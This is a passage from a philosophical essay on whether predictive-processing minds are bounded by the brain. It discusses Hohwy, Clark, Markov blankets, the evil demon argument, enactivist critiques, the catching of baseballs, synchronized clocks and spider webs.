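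Clark adds a case from digestion to show that inert things can be parts of working systems. Some birds swallow stones that grind food in the gizzard, a muscular part of the stomach. The stones do nothing by themselves, but they help to keep the bird alive. Clark proposes that, to be part of a mind, a resource needs at most to be suitably embedded in a larger system that minimizes prediction error. Expected error reduction governs when the alien's brain stores and retrieves pictures, and Clark thinks that is enough. He allows that one could also describe this as a way of playing the role Hohwy asks for.

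The alien is a good counterexample to the requirement that every part of a mind pass predictions and errors. Hohwy could keep the requirement and say that the picture store is inside the alien's head but outside its mind, which would fit his functionalism. That would sound odd, but partly because we assume that any information store inside a head must be mental, a prejudice Clark wants us to give up.

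The gizzard stones help Clark less. They show that an inert thing can be part of what keeps an animal alive, but a bird's fat reserves also keep it alive and are not part of its mind. Clark himself points out that the boundary of a metabolism need not match the boundary of a mind. So he too needs a reason to infer that what belongs to the system that persists also belongs to the system that thinks. The lack of a reason to link the two systems also weakened Hohwy's argument in the other direction.

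Embedding is too weak to be a sufficient condition. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella looks at the sky because she expects looking to reduce her uncertainty more than guessing would. The error-minimizing process governs when she consults the sky and what she does with the result, but the sky isn't part of her mind. Clark could also require that the agent stored the information in the outside resource, as the alien does. This would exclude the sky, but not a friend she has asked to remember a phone number.

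Under the stricter conditions Clark and Chalmers proposed, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he nearly always has it with him, can easily get at its contents, and accepts them without checking. These conditions exclude most friends and strangers. But they come from reflection on what we ordinarily call belief, and the theory of self-evidencing does not require them.

A stricter test would count a thing as part of the mind only if it shapes the system's predictions without the system first having to sense it. The connections between Inga's neurons would pass, and so would an implanted chip that fed stored addresses directly into her cortex, but Otto's notebook would fail. On this test, minds could extend beyond the brain, although Otto's has not. Clark could fairly object that reading the notebook counts as sensing only if the notebook is outside the system. If the system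 includes both Otto and his notebook, reading happens inside it. The test therefore assumes the boundary it was supposed to find, and some critics think that Markov blankets have the same weakness.

### Scientists, spices and shared models

Hohwy's case relies on comparing brains to statisticians. A statistician who has rainfall samples and their average still does not have the rain. Similarly, he argues, a brain has its input and its model, but the causes of the input remain out of reach. Fabry (2017), in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, objects that this analogy cannot make an internalist reading of prediction error minimization conceptually necessary. She reconsiders what the evidentiary boundary explains and argues that the theory is fully consistent with approaches that emphasize the body and its interactions. She recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that different kinds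 of explanation can be legitimate, over Hohwy's reliance on one kind.

The objection seems right about necessity. The analogy supports a distinction between a model and the thing it models, but it doesn't establish what the model is made of. In science, a model may exist partly on paper and partly on a computer, with several people each understanding only some of it. If brains are like scientists, this part of the comparison favours Clark. Hohwy can reply that he was comparing the logic of inference, not the physical means of carrying it out, but then the analogy no longer supports a boundary around neurons in particular.

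In *Extended active inference* (2020), Constant, Clark and colleagues, including Friston, try to build a positive case for extension from the same formalism. They start from cognitive niche construction, in which organisms create and maintain models of cause and effect in their surroundings and use them to guide behaviour. One of their examples is a tradition of spicing food. Spices can kill microbes in meat, so a cook who follows the tradition avoids illness without knowing anything about microbes. The tradition in effect stores the result of earlier generations' experience, which saves the cook the effort of learning it. Constant and colleagues describe people and their niche as sharing a model that both help to improve.

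They take this to vindicate the parity principle, because one formalism describes both the reduction of surprise in the brain and its reduction through external resources. But a common description doesn't make two things parts of one system. The same equation describes a swinging pendulum and a simple electrical circuit, and the pendulum isn't part of the circuit. So one can agree, as Teoharie does, that a phone is unusually good at reducing error without counting it as part of the mind. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* also objects that Constant and colleagues do not address the usual conditions for extension. This may be a little harsh, since they argue that people come to trust the cues in their niche and depend on them over long periods. But trust and long dependence aren't enough to make something part of the mind, since people also trust and depend on bridges.

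### Catching a ball

The baseball outfielder is one of the standard examples in this debate. Fielders seem to catch a ball by running so that its image keeps moving in a steady way. In one version of this method they keep the ball's path across the visual field straight, and in another they cancel any apparent acceleration. This is simpler than estimating the ball's speed and direction, calculating where it will land and running there.

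It is easy to check that the second version works. Suppose a ball heads straight towards the fielder with a forward speed of 20 metres per second and an upward speed of 20. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared and ignoring air resistance, the ball lands 80 metres away after 4 seconds. The height of its image depends on the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. For someone standing where the ball will land, this ratio equals gt/2v, where g is gravity, t is time and v is forward speed, so it rises at a constant rate. Anyone standing elsewhere sees the image speed up or slow down:

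| Where the fielder stands | Ratio at 1 s | Ratio at 2 s | Ratio at 3 s | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m from the bat | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Image speeds up, so run back |
| 80 m from the bat | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Image rises steadily, so stay |
| 100 m from the bat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 | Image slows down, so run in |

The fielder runs so as to keep one quantity steady, without working out the ball's speed or landing point, or building a replica of the scene to reason about. In earlier work, Clark took this as evidence that the senses can act as an open channel between agent and world. The running fielder and the moving ball form a temporary circuit that solves the problem.

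Hohwy interprets the same behaviour as inference with a simple model. The brain predicts a straight path for the image, treats any deviation as prediction error and removes it by running. Prediction error minimization favours simple models and predictions that the brain expects to be precise, so it doesn't require a detailed model of the physics. A policy of keeping the image on a straight path meets both criteria.

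This part of Hohwy's reading is convincing, because the strategy consists of comparing an input with an expected value and acting on the difference. He also claims that the fielder can sample so sparingly only because her brain already models many causes, including wind and the spin of the ball. The strategy gives little support for this. If a gust slows the ball, its image slows and the fielder runs in, whether or not she has any model of wind. She does need to have learned how her own running changes what she sees. The example therefore supports Clark's view of how little a brain may need to represent, but both his account and Hohwy's can describe the same control loop, and neither description settles whether the running is part of the mind.

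### Frozen faces and faulty mice

Embodied cognition covers many different theses, and even Burr and Jones, in a reply to Hohwy, allow that he may be right to reject some of them. The claim that bodily processes contribute to understanding can at least be tested. David Havas and colleagues did so in 2010 with about 40 people having their first cosmetic Botox injections for frown lines. They read happy, sad and angry sentences before the injections, which temporarily paralyse muscles, and again two weeks later, pressing a button after finishing each sentence. In one sentence Clark cites, the reader's closest friend has just been hospitalized. After the injections, people took longer to read the sad and angry sentences, but not the happy ones.

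The experiment is good evidence of causal dependence because the researchers intervened on the muscle and compared the same people before and after. A general slowing, from tiredness for instance, should have affected the happy sentences as well. Clark also cites a 2011 study in which David Neal and Tanya Chartrand strengthened facial feedback with a gel that made the facial muscles work against resistance. He describes the result as faster reading, but Neal and Chartrand measured how accurately people perceived emotions, so their study supports facial feedback without replicating the reading result. In 2016, 17 laboratories tested 1,894 people and failed to replicate another well-known facial feedback finding, that people rate cartoons as funnier while holding a pen between their teeth. That study tested amusement, so it is only loosely relevant to reading, but it is a reason for caution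 about one experiment with 40 patients.

Even a perfectly reliable effect of facial expression on reading would fit both the internalist and the enactive view. Clark suggests that signals from the face give the brain further evidence about what a sentence means, helping it settle on an interpretation sooner. Hohwy could agree and count the face as one more hidden cause. Dimming the lights also slows reading, but nobody concludes that the lamp is part of understanding a sentence. The face differs from the lamp because a sad sentence can make the reader frown, and the frown then affects her reading. But two-way influence isn't enough either, since reading also leads her to turn the page, which changes what she reads, and the page still seems to be only a source of input. Clark grants that it remains an open question whether the facial expression is part of the process or an input to it.

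Dobromir Dotov, Lin Nie and Anthony Chemero looked for a more direct sign that a person and a tool form one system. In their 2010 experiments, people controlled an object on a screen with a computer mouse, and the researchers disrupted the link between the two for part of the task. They measured how small fluctuations in hand movement were correlated over time. In many natural signals, the power at frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f^β, where a β of 0 means that the fluctuations are independent and a β near 1 means that they remain correlated over long periods. Hand movements showed these long-lasting correlations while the mouse worked, but the correlations weakened when it malfunctioned. In a second experiment, the malfunction also interfered with a simultaneous mental task, which suggests that it drew people's attention to the tool.

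Dotov, Nie and Chemero concluded that a person and a working computer mouse form a single extended device. They relied on the idea that long-lasting correlations are typical of systems whose parts interact so closely that their contributions cannot be separated. But adding several independent fluctuations, some fast and some slow, can produce nearly the same pattern. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of close interaction, and even weaker evidence that the interacting parts form a mind.

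The change during the malfunction does show that the hand's movements depend on whether the mouse works. Hohwy's theory also predicts this. A faulty mouse produces large prediction errors, and the brain responds by attending to them and making abrupt corrections, which would break up the slow pattern in the hand. The lapse in the mental task also fits the theory, because attention given to the mouse is unavailable for the task. A pavement that suddenly turned icy would probably also change the rhythm of a person's steps and interrupt her conversation, even though it was never part of her mind.

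## Does inference behind a boundary cut the mind off from the world?

Hohwy and his critics can agree completely about how a faulty computer mouse affects a person's attention and still disagree about what kind of contact she has with the mouse. On Hohwy's account, she only ever infers that it is there. He describes the mind as "inferentially secluded" from the world, and many enactivists think a theory that implies this must contain a mistake.

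### The demon behind the veil

Descartes imagined a demon that devotes all its power to deceiving him. In the version Hohwy discusses in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, a demon or a scientist controls all of an agent's sensory states and supplies the same input that trains, trees and people would. The agent's model has access only to its own states and those of its Markov blanket, and these are alike in both cases. Bayes' rule shows how little the input can then do:

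p(demon | s) / p(world | s) = [p(s | demon) / p(s | world)] × [p(demon) / p(world)]

If the demon imitates the ordinary world perfectly, the input is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the first factor on the right is 1. Someone who starts out thinking the demon a million times less likely than the ordinary world should still think so after sixty years of sensory input.

Hohwy concludes that no perceptual belief is ever justified, because the evidence for it cannot exclude the alternative. The equation doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A footprint in the snow doesn't exclude a hoaxer, yet a householder who knows that hoaxers are rare may reasonably believe that a burglar left it. The equation does show that confidence in an ordinary world has to come from the agent's priors. On Hohwy's theory, evolution and experience shaped those priors, but in the demon's world the demon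 may have shaped them.

One can also deny that the deceived agent and the ordinary one have the same evidence. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, a 2025 chapter in epistemology, argues that evidence includes publicly known facts about the external world, which a victim of radical deception would lack. On this view, an astronomer has the red shift itself as evidence, while her deceived twin has only the appearance of one. The chapter allows that deceived thinkers can still often have justified beliefs. Hohwy uses "evidence" for the input s in p(s | m), which is the same for both astronomers, so the chapter doesn't challenge his boundary. But it suggests that a brain's model and a person may have different evidence. If they do, a sceptical conclusion about the model needs further argument before it applies to the person.

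Hohwy uses scepticism more to distinguish theories of mind than to find a way of defeating it. He thinks scepticism arises when a system has only indirect access to the world, through representations it forms behind a sensory veil. If the mind extends into the environment, or manages without representations, there is no veil behind which the demon could deceive it. Some enactivists therefore treat scepticism as a sign of a bad, internalist theory. Hohwy accepts that his own theory invites scepticism, but he doubts that the alternatives are better. If a theory doesn't distinguish a belief from what the belief is about, it is hard to see how anyone could have beliefs, and he thinks it would be a "pyrrhic victory" to escape scepticism by giving up belief and knowledge.

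### What a vat would need

The modern version of the story replaces the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat. In 2011 Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli tried to turn this version against internalists by asking what the vat would have to provide. As Hohwy reports their argument, a brain actively regulates its own condition, so it seems to need, as a matter of natural law, a body or something that does a body's job, in suitable surroundings. A vat that met these requirements would amount to a substitute body. Thompson and Cosmelli infer that the mind is embodied even in the sceptic's story, and that the story therefore in some sense undermines itself.

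Hohwy agrees that a brain needs something outside it to keep it going. But a woman whose brain is in a vat is mistaken if she believes she has an ordinary body and is standing in her kitchen, even if the vat sustains her brain just as a body would. Thompson and Cosmelli make a better case that a brain depends on constant exchange with something like a body. That leaves open whether the body is part of the mind or only one of its causes.

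In *Busting out* (*Noûs*, December 2017), Clark denies that predictive brains imply minds confined to the skull. He considers scepticism beside the point and grants that nobody can rule out being in a vat. As he restates his view in his reply to Hohwy, embodied theorists instead reject a "richly reconstructive" picture of the mind, in which the brain uses the senses to build a detailed inner copy of the scene, consults the copy to decide what to do, and moves the body only to carry out the decision. In the alternative, which Clark calls the radical version of the theory in *Radical predictive processing*, the brain relies on quick strategies that need little computation and use action to solve part of the problem. A woman in a vat could still count on her fingers and leave sticky notes around her office, and an envatted Otto could still look things up in his notebook. The fingers, notes and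 notebook would be software in the vat, but she and Otto would rely on them just as heavily.

Hohwy replies that this makes scepticism irrelevant only to the question of how rich internal models are. Thompson and Cosmelli, among others, count it against a theory if it allows that an evil demon could be deceiving us, so scepticism still matters for assessing their views.

Both seem to be right. A fielder who catches a ball by keeping its image steady needs only a sparse model, but a demon could fool her as easily as it could fool a physicist with a detailed model. A mind is open to this kind of deception because it has a boundary, wherever that boundary lies, so being open to it is a poor sign of neurocentric internalism. If a mind consisted of Otto and his notebook, a demon who controlled everything outside them could still deceive it.

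### What the demon has to get right

Hohwy next asks whether action improves the agent's position. He starts from an example Hans Reichenbach published in 1938. An observer lives in a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast images on one wall, and mirrors cast images of the same birds on another, so she sees ten shapes in two groups that move together. Reichenbach thought the match was evidence that the two groups had a common cause, with five birds outside rather than ten. Elliott Sober objected that this assumes a common cause is more likely than coincidence, which the shapes alone can't establish.

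Sober's remedy is for the observer to intervene. If she holds one of two matching variables fixed and the other carries on as before, the first wasn't causing the second, which is some evidence that something else causes both. She might also wave a hand to scare the birds and see whether all ten shapes scatter. She can answer questions about causes this way that would be hard to answer by watching. Intervening won't expose a demon, though, because a demon would also be a common cause.

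Hohwy adds that the demon must respond to what the agent does. Suppose she predicts the feeling of a raised arm, a prediction that would normally set off her reflexes. Here her prediction error will fall only if the demon registers the outgoing signals and supplies the feeling of an arm going up. If she then tries to hail a cab, the demon has to show her one stopping or not, depending on what she does. It can't prepare everything in advance, because she is a noisy system with her own history of learning, and she may revise her opinion on one occasion and act at once on another. If the demon doesn't cooperate, her error will grow. For a while she will only adjust her model, but in the long run, according to the free energy principle, she will cease to exist, and the deception will end.

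So the agent's actions synchronize the demon's states with her own, which Hohwy calls entraining the demon. He sets aside a demon that always guesses right by chance and one that knows the laws of nature and the starting conditions perfectly. He also sets aside a world in which the agent's actions directly cause her sensations.

Hohwy concludes from entrainment that the deceived agent is right about much of the causal and statistical structure around her, but ignorant of what the things in it are. Her model contains a good deal about arms, such as that they tend to go up when friends are near, and less readily when she is tired or something heavy is resting on them. If we remove the names, we are left with the claim that some things x, y and z exist and stand in these causal and statistical relations to one another and to her. In the demon's world, x is some state of the demon's rather than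 an arm, but Hohwy argues that the claim is still true, since otherwise acting on the model wouldn't keep her error low. She also misses some of the structure, such as the demon's wish to keep her alive.

This result depends on action, because an agent that acts tests its model against how the world responds. A system that only watched would have to change its model to fit whatever input arrived, which leaves much more room for false models.

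Hohwy may be claiming slightly too much here. The agent's actions will have the results she expects only if her input depends on them as her model implies. Suppose she leaves a key in a drawer, goes out and comes back. A demon that runs a simulated house will have some lasting state that functions as the key. But a demon could also use a list that gives the right input for every possible history of actions. With two options at each of ten moments, the list needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries for the last moment, and none of them functions as a key. She would know what to expect on opening the drawer, yet no lasting thing would have the relations her model ascribes to the key. The list for a lifetime would be absurdly long, so perhaps this demon belongs with the ones Hohwy sets aside. Still, entrainment by itself guarantees only that she is right about how her input depends on what she does.

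Clark welcomes the entrained demon. He thinks it shows that the structure of the world we experience is just a set of possible encounters, which depend on human needs and on what our bodies and surroundings let us do. He also mentions a bolder view, which he and David Chalmers have both defended, that arms and notebooks in the vat are real and that the demon has changed only what they are made of. Nobody is deceived on that view, but Clark says his case doesn't need it. Hohwy thinks the result weakens scepticism without removing it.

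### Is the brain a scientist?

All of this assumes that the agent makes inferences. Anderson, in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, argues that Hohwy's internalism comes from his model of perception, not from predictive processing. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) develop the most detailed alternative in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*. They reject a model of perception that goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that perception is unconscious inference. On this view, sensations are meagre and ambiguous, and the brain uses what it already knows to work out their causes, much as a scientist tests hypotheses. Hohwy adopts this view, and Friston often uses its language. Bruineberg and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that the view doesn't fit the free energy principle.

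Bruineberg and colleagues argue first that the principle applies to the whole animal in its environment. Their main example is body temperature. Each kind of animal has a probability distribution describing the conditions in which it stays alive, and for human temperature it peaks at 37 °C. If we treat this as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C (an invented figure), a reading of 39.8 is (39.8 − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²), or about 15.7 nats, more surprising than a reading of 37. A feverish woman whose brain merely came to expect 39.8 would not survive for long, because her enzymes work best at 37. She has to cool down or go to a doctor. Bruineberg and colleagues call surprise relative to this distribution embodied surprisal, and they point out that only action lowers it. Since surprise depends on the kind of animal and on where it lives, they treat body and surroundings as a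 complementary pair.

The link from free energy to embodied surprisal is looser than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest. Free energy is a bound on surprise under the system's own model, so it limits embodied surprisal only if that model assigns high probability to the conditions the body needs. If the feverish woman's model changed so that it assigned high probability to a temperature of 39.8°C, her free energy could be low while she was dying. Bruineberg and colleagues do say that the two distributions have to be compatible, so survival depends on a good fit between model, body and surroundings.

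It doesn't follow that the surroundings are part of what minimizes free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues sometimes say that the whole organism minimizes it and sometimes apply the principle to the whole animal–environment system. If the organism does the minimizing, Hohwy's boundary moves out to the skin but remains. If the animal and environment do it together, the animal has nothing left to adapt to. Bruineberg and colleagues don't want that result either, because they insist that the two are coupled and not fused.

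Bruineberg and colleagues next argue that active inference is unlike testing a hypothesis, because the organism makes its predictions come true. A good scientist accepts an unwelcome result, but an organism often can't safely do so. A man who trips on the stairs may have good evidence that he is about to break his neck, and he could keep his prediction error low by predicting that. Instead, his brain has to treat the fall as very unlikely and do whatever will restore his balance. They write that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one, because it assumes from the start that it is alive and is ready to manipulate the experiment to make that true.

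Hohwy had already described action as changing the data to fit the hypothesis. He had also noted that someone sinking through the sea with a weight tied to her feet gains nothing by perceiving her situation unless she can act on it. Bruineberg and colleagues think he misses what this implies for his theory. An accurate picture of the sea helps her only if it leads her to cut the rope with the knife in her pocket. They add that Hohwy takes an agent's goals for granted, when a theory of self-organization ought to explain them. On their account, perceiving and acting are parts of a single process of getting ready to act.

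But the sinking woman has to be right about where the rope and the knife are, or she'll drown despite aiming for the right outcome. Someone who rigs an experiment needs to know how the apparatus works, probably better than an honest colleague does. A strong bias about how things should turn out is compatible with careful inference about how things stand, and Bayes' rule sets no limit on how lopsided a prior may be. The argument does correct the view that the brain collects truths for their own sake. In their third argument, they take up the separate question of whether working out the knife's position counts as inference.

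### Having a model and being one

Friston writes that an agent is a model of its world rather than having one, and Bruineberg and colleagues build much of their account on this remark. Having a model, in the familiar sense, means having something that stands for something else and that one can consult. In Clark's example, a woman thousands of miles from home uses a mental layout of her house to count its windows.

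An agent is a model of its surroundings if it fits them, and Bruineberg and colleagues give two minimal conditions for this. The agent's structure and organization must include skills that complement its surroundings, and the agent and surroundings together must tend towards a balance, which Bruineberg and colleagues call a grip on the situation. Clark compares such a model to the shape of a boat, which reflects how the ocean moves. An engineer could learn something about waves by studying the hull, but the boat doesn't use its hull as a source of information about them.

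Bruineberg and colleagues propose states of action readiness in place of an inner description of the world. These states prepare an animal to respond to affordances, the actions its surroundings make possible given its abilities. When an animal's blood sugar falls, for example, what it anticipates changes, and it looks for food. It may feel the mismatch with its surroundings as a tension, and a relevant affordance, such as an apple it can eat, draws it to act in a way that reduces the tension.

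Precision determines which affordances stand out. In Hohwy's theory, precision measures how far to trust a signal, and Bruineberg and colleagues think that trust can't depend on sensory evidence alone. People feel drawn to answer a ringing phone when they are alone but not during a conversation, though the sound is equally clear each time. The difference comes from their needs, habits and sense of when answering is socially acceptable.

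This describes much of daily life well, since people rarely seem to consult anything before reaching for a cup, but it is less clear how much of Hohwy's account it leaves out. Something in the person has to be sensitive to the fact that the phone is ringing and that somebody is talking to her. Clark once suggested that grip might be the new representation, but Bruineberg and colleagues deny this. They say that on his view the model estimates the current state of the organism in its environment, while on theirs it prepares the organism to act. But a state could do both, and being ready to answer a phone seems to involve being right or wrong about whether it rang.

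### Two clocks on a beam

The third argument of Bruineberg and colleagues is that Friston uses "inference" in too weak a sense to support Helmholtz's account of perception. In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of simple interacting subsystems. Groups with Markov blankets formed, and the states inside a blanket came to vary reliably with states outside it. Friston described this as the inside inferring the outside. Bruineberg and colleagues call it synchronization, and illustrate it with an observation by the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam synchronize because each one moves the beam slightly and the beam moves the other.

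A standard simplified model makes the process easy to follow. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the positions of the two clocks in their cycles, ω₁ and ω₂ the speeds at which they would run alone, and K the strength of the link through the beam:

dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of the gap φ = θ₁ − θ₂:

dφ/dt = (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2K sin φ

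The gap stops changing when sin φ = (ω₁ − ω₂) / 2K. A sine can't exceed 1, so this can happen only if the difference in speed is no greater than 2K. For a difference of 0.1 radians per second:

| Strength of the link (K) | What happens | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (beam clamped) | Clocks drift apart | None |
| 0.04 | Clocks still drift | None |
| 0.10 | Clocks lock together | 30° |
| 0.20 | Clocks lock together | 14.5° |

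(Huygens' own clocks settled into opposite swings, which requires a change of sign in the equations but makes each clock just as good a guide to the other.)

Once the clocks are locked, anyone who knows the position of one can predict the position of the other. In this sense, each clock is a model of the other, though it does not contain one. One can even describe the process in Bayesian terms, since surprise falls as the clocks synchronize. But the equations contain only two speeds and a link between the clocks, with no term for a representation. They are also symmetrical, so neither clock is the one doing the inferring. Whether the clocks lock depends on the whole arrangement, including how flexible the beam is. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that talk of inference is unnecessary here, and that if the free energy principle requires only this kind of synchronization, it gives no reason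 to prefer Hohwy's theory to a radical enactive one.

Hohwy uses the same clocks to describe the agent and her demon. Each has a Markov blanket and drives the other, so they end up oscillating together. He says that in the process the demon infers the agent's internal states, just as she infers the causes of her input.

Both uses treat the clocks as systems with a blanket between them, which is not as obvious as it seems. Bruineberg and colleagues say that the beam is the blanket, because the clocks don't synchronize when someone holds it still. This shows that the beam carries the influence between the clocks, but not that the clocks are independent given the beam's observed movement, as the definition of a blanket requires. Both pendulums push the beam, so knowing how it moved can make one clock informative about the other, just as knowing that the lawn is wet can make rain informative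 about whether the sprinkler was on.

Even if the beam does qualify, the comparison is a problem for Hohwy. If locking together is enough for inference, then a clock infers, and a deceived agent who has entrained her demon knows no more by doing so than a clock does. Hohwy's claim that she gets the structure of her world right depends on her having a model with many levels and interacting causes, which a clock lacks. So the mutual oscillation can't be what gives her knowledge.

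The clock example also gives Bruineberg and colleagues only limited support, because it shows that one system can track another without inference but leaves open how brains do it. We can't learn how an astronomer predicts an eclipse from the fact that a young sunflower follows the sun without calculating anything. Replacing inference with synchronization doesn't get rid of the demon either, since an agent who is merely synchronized with her surroundings would be equally synchronized with a demon that supplied the same input. Bruineberg and colleagues can reply that such an agent has no hypothesis that could be false, but this brings back Hohwy's question of whether she has any beliefs.

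### Counting windows from abroad

Clocks stay in step only while something connects them, but the woman counting her windows from thousands of miles away receives no input from them. Someone choosing between two routes has to compare the input she would get on each, and will get at most one of them. Internalists can argue that present coupling explains neither case, because the windows are absent and the input from the routes doesn't exist yet. They can add that the woman must have a model that runs without current input, and that this model must represent the windows because it can be wrong about them, as when she counts eleven and there are twelve. Bruineberg and colleagues credit Anil Seth and Clark with versions of this objection, so it isn't limited to neurocentric internalists.

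They reply that planning and imagining may reuse the skills we have for dealing with things that are present. People also arrange their surroundings to support their thinking, as do the architects Rietveld has studied at work. They say that how much comes from the person and how much from her surroundings is an empirical question to settle case by case. They leave open whether any of this requires representations, though they prefer to explain even higher cognition through readiness for affordances.

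The appeal to surroundings works well for an architect with a sketch in front of her, but not for a woman counting her windows with her eyes shut. She may imagine walking from room to room, reusing her skill at finding her way around the house. But she does this without perceiving the house, her count is right only if the imagined walk follows the actual layout, and she relies on the answer. That is most of what internalists mean by a representation, whatever skills it grew out of. Internalists have the better argument here, at least until enactivists can explain the wrong answer of eleven without saying that she misrepresented her house.

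Their success doesn't establish that the model is in the brain. *Extending the Predictive Mind* (2022) starts from the same feature of planning, the comparison of prediction errors expected under different scenarios, and argues that it leads naturally to using resources outside the body. Someone planning a trip can compare the errors she expects if she relies on memory with those she expects if she takes a map, and pick up the map. The paper presents this as a solution to an old puzzle about how brains recruit the right outside resources at the right moment. The brain seems to do the recruiting, which suits Hohwy, but it recruits different things for different tasks and drops them afterwards. If any of these things become parts of the mind while in use, the mind's boundary changes each time she picks up the map or puts it away.

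## Can a mind have several boundaries, or a boundary that moves?

Most people would deny that a map becomes part of a woman's mind when she picks it up and stops being part of it when she puts it away. David Chalmers, who proposed the extended mind with Clark, described the thought behind this reaction in 2008. On the ordinary view, the world affects a mind through perception and the mind affects the world through action, so "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental". The woman has to look at the map to use it, so the map comes before perception and falls outside her mind. Chalmers considered this the most serious challenge to the extended mind.

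Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, accept that perception and action bound the mind but deny that this confines it to the head. They restate the ordinary view using Markov blankets, with sensory states replacing perception and active states replacing action. They admit that the ordinary concepts don't translate exactly into the statistical ones, but perception and action, like sensory and active states, stand between an inside and an outside. The definition of a Markov blanket doesn't mention eyes, ears or hands, so it is no longer obvious that perception has to start at the sense organs.

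### The spider and its web

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein want to test what belongs to a mind without assuming whether minds extend. They start from systems that produce and maintain their own blankets by keeping their prediction error low in the long run. Something lies inside the boundary if it helps constitute the active inference by which such a system keeps itself organized. They leave open whether brains literally make inferences, since they need only that scientists can model brains that way. They also don't require every part to exchange predictions and errors with the rest, so the test doesn't exclude notebooks from the start.

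*The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a shorter statement of the argument, uses blankets to argue for an extended boundary in three steps. First, blankets occur at many scales, from large molecules to whole people, so the fact that the brain has one doesn't make that blanket the boundary of the mind. Second, a blanket separates a system from its surroundings only while the two keep interacting. A cell that took in no materials, for example, would soon lose its membrane. Third, on Hohwy's own account, a mind must keep its error low in the long run, and what counts as error depends on the creature's phenotype (its characteristic body and behaviour) and on the niche in which it develops. The paper concludes that the blanket should go around the whole embodied agent, and for some creatures around more than the body.

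The main example is a spider that catches its food in a web. When a fly hits the web, a thread vibrates, receptors in the spider's legs respond to the thread, and its nervous system responds to the receptors. Let f stand for the fly, t for the thread, r for the receptors and n for the nervous system. If we leave out the spider's own movements, the probabilities form a chain:

p(f, t, r, n) = p(f) p(t | f) p(r | t) p(n | r)

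Once we know what the spider's receptors are doing, we can learn nothing more about its nervous system from the thread or the fly, so the receptors form a blanket around the nervous system. The thread also forms a blanket, with the receptors inside it, because once we know what the thread is doing, we can learn nothing more about the receptors or the nervous system from the fly. If we draw the boundary at the thread, the web is an extension of the spider's sensory surface. *The Markov Blanketed Mind* favours this boundary because the spider continually produces and maintains the web and uses it to keep its long-run error low. The paper treats Otto's notebook the same way, because maintaining it helps him find his way around.

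The chain shows that the outer boundary is possible, but the argument for preferring it depends on upkeep, and upkeep is too broad a criterion. A woman who repairs her roof every autumn maintains something that keeps her temperature within bounds, but the roof isn't part of her mind. A web is a better candidate than a roof because it also carries signals. Some spiders pull their threads tighter when they are hungry, which makes the web respond more to small prey and looks rather like paying attention. But if that is the reason to include the web, it counts because of its role in handling information, not because it helps the spider survive. The test also requires a "constitutive" contribution, which is what the two sides were arguing about. Facchin objects more generally that using Markov blankets to decide whether minds extend is circular.

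### Blankets made of blankets

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argues that blankets arise wherever systems affect each other only at short range, because distant systems can then influence one another only through what lies between them. The same reasoning applies when the systems are themselves cells. This helps explain the claim that blankets occur at many scales, even though a blanket around a cell seems quite different from one around an animal.

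Suppose 19 cells are packed in a hexagon, with one in the middle, a ring of 6 around it and a ring of 12 around those. Each cell affects only the cells it touches, and only through its membrane. If we treat whole cells as the units, the inner 7 touch only other cells in the cluster, while the outer 12 also touch the surroundings. Someone who knows the current states of all 19 can predict what the inner 7 will do next without knowing anything about the surroundings. The outer ring is therefore a blanket for the cluster, although each cell in it still has its own blanket. A group of such clusters can form a larger blanket in the same way, and so on up to organs and animals.

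Larger systems also change more slowly. According to *Answering Schrödinger's question*, changes that reduce free energy at one level look like fast random fluctuations at the next level up. When a skin cell closes a channel in its membrane, it may be keeping its own chemistry within bounds, but at the level of the whole person the change is noise. The slower dynamics of the larger system also limit what its parts do. A fever, for instance, changes the conditions for every cell in the body.

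In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) use this picture to argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that its boundary need not match the organism's physical surface. They describe blankets of blankets, ranging from single cells to people and extending to parts of the local environment. They do not show these layers forming, but point to simulations for that.

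In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) gave each small element of a simulated group a prior belief that it belonged to a larger blanketed structure, in which it could interact with only some of the other elements. As the elements minimized free energy, larger structures with blankets of their own emerged. When the signals between elements had a short range, these structures looked much like cells or the compartments inside them.

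This is good evidence that blankets can form out of smaller blankets, but weaker evidence that they tend to. The elements expected from the start to be part of something larger, and the simulation doesn't explain where that expectation comes from. Palacios and colleagues compare the expectation to what genes provide, which is reasonable for the cells of an embryo, since they share a genome that evolved to build a body. But a thread of silk or a page of a notebook has no such expectation. The simulation therefore supports layers inside an organism much better than a layer that includes the environment.

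### Choosing a boundary to suit the question

Ramstead and colleagues think that if a person contains many blankets, it is a mistake to pick one as the boundary of her mind for all purposes. They use "essentialism" for the view that cognition has a single privileged boundary, and they attribute it to those who choose the brain, those who choose the active body, and those who study thinking only in its cultural setting. They also reject the "Equal Partner Principle" of some radical enactivists, which forbids giving the brain priority over the body and environment, because they think some explanations have to give the brain priority.

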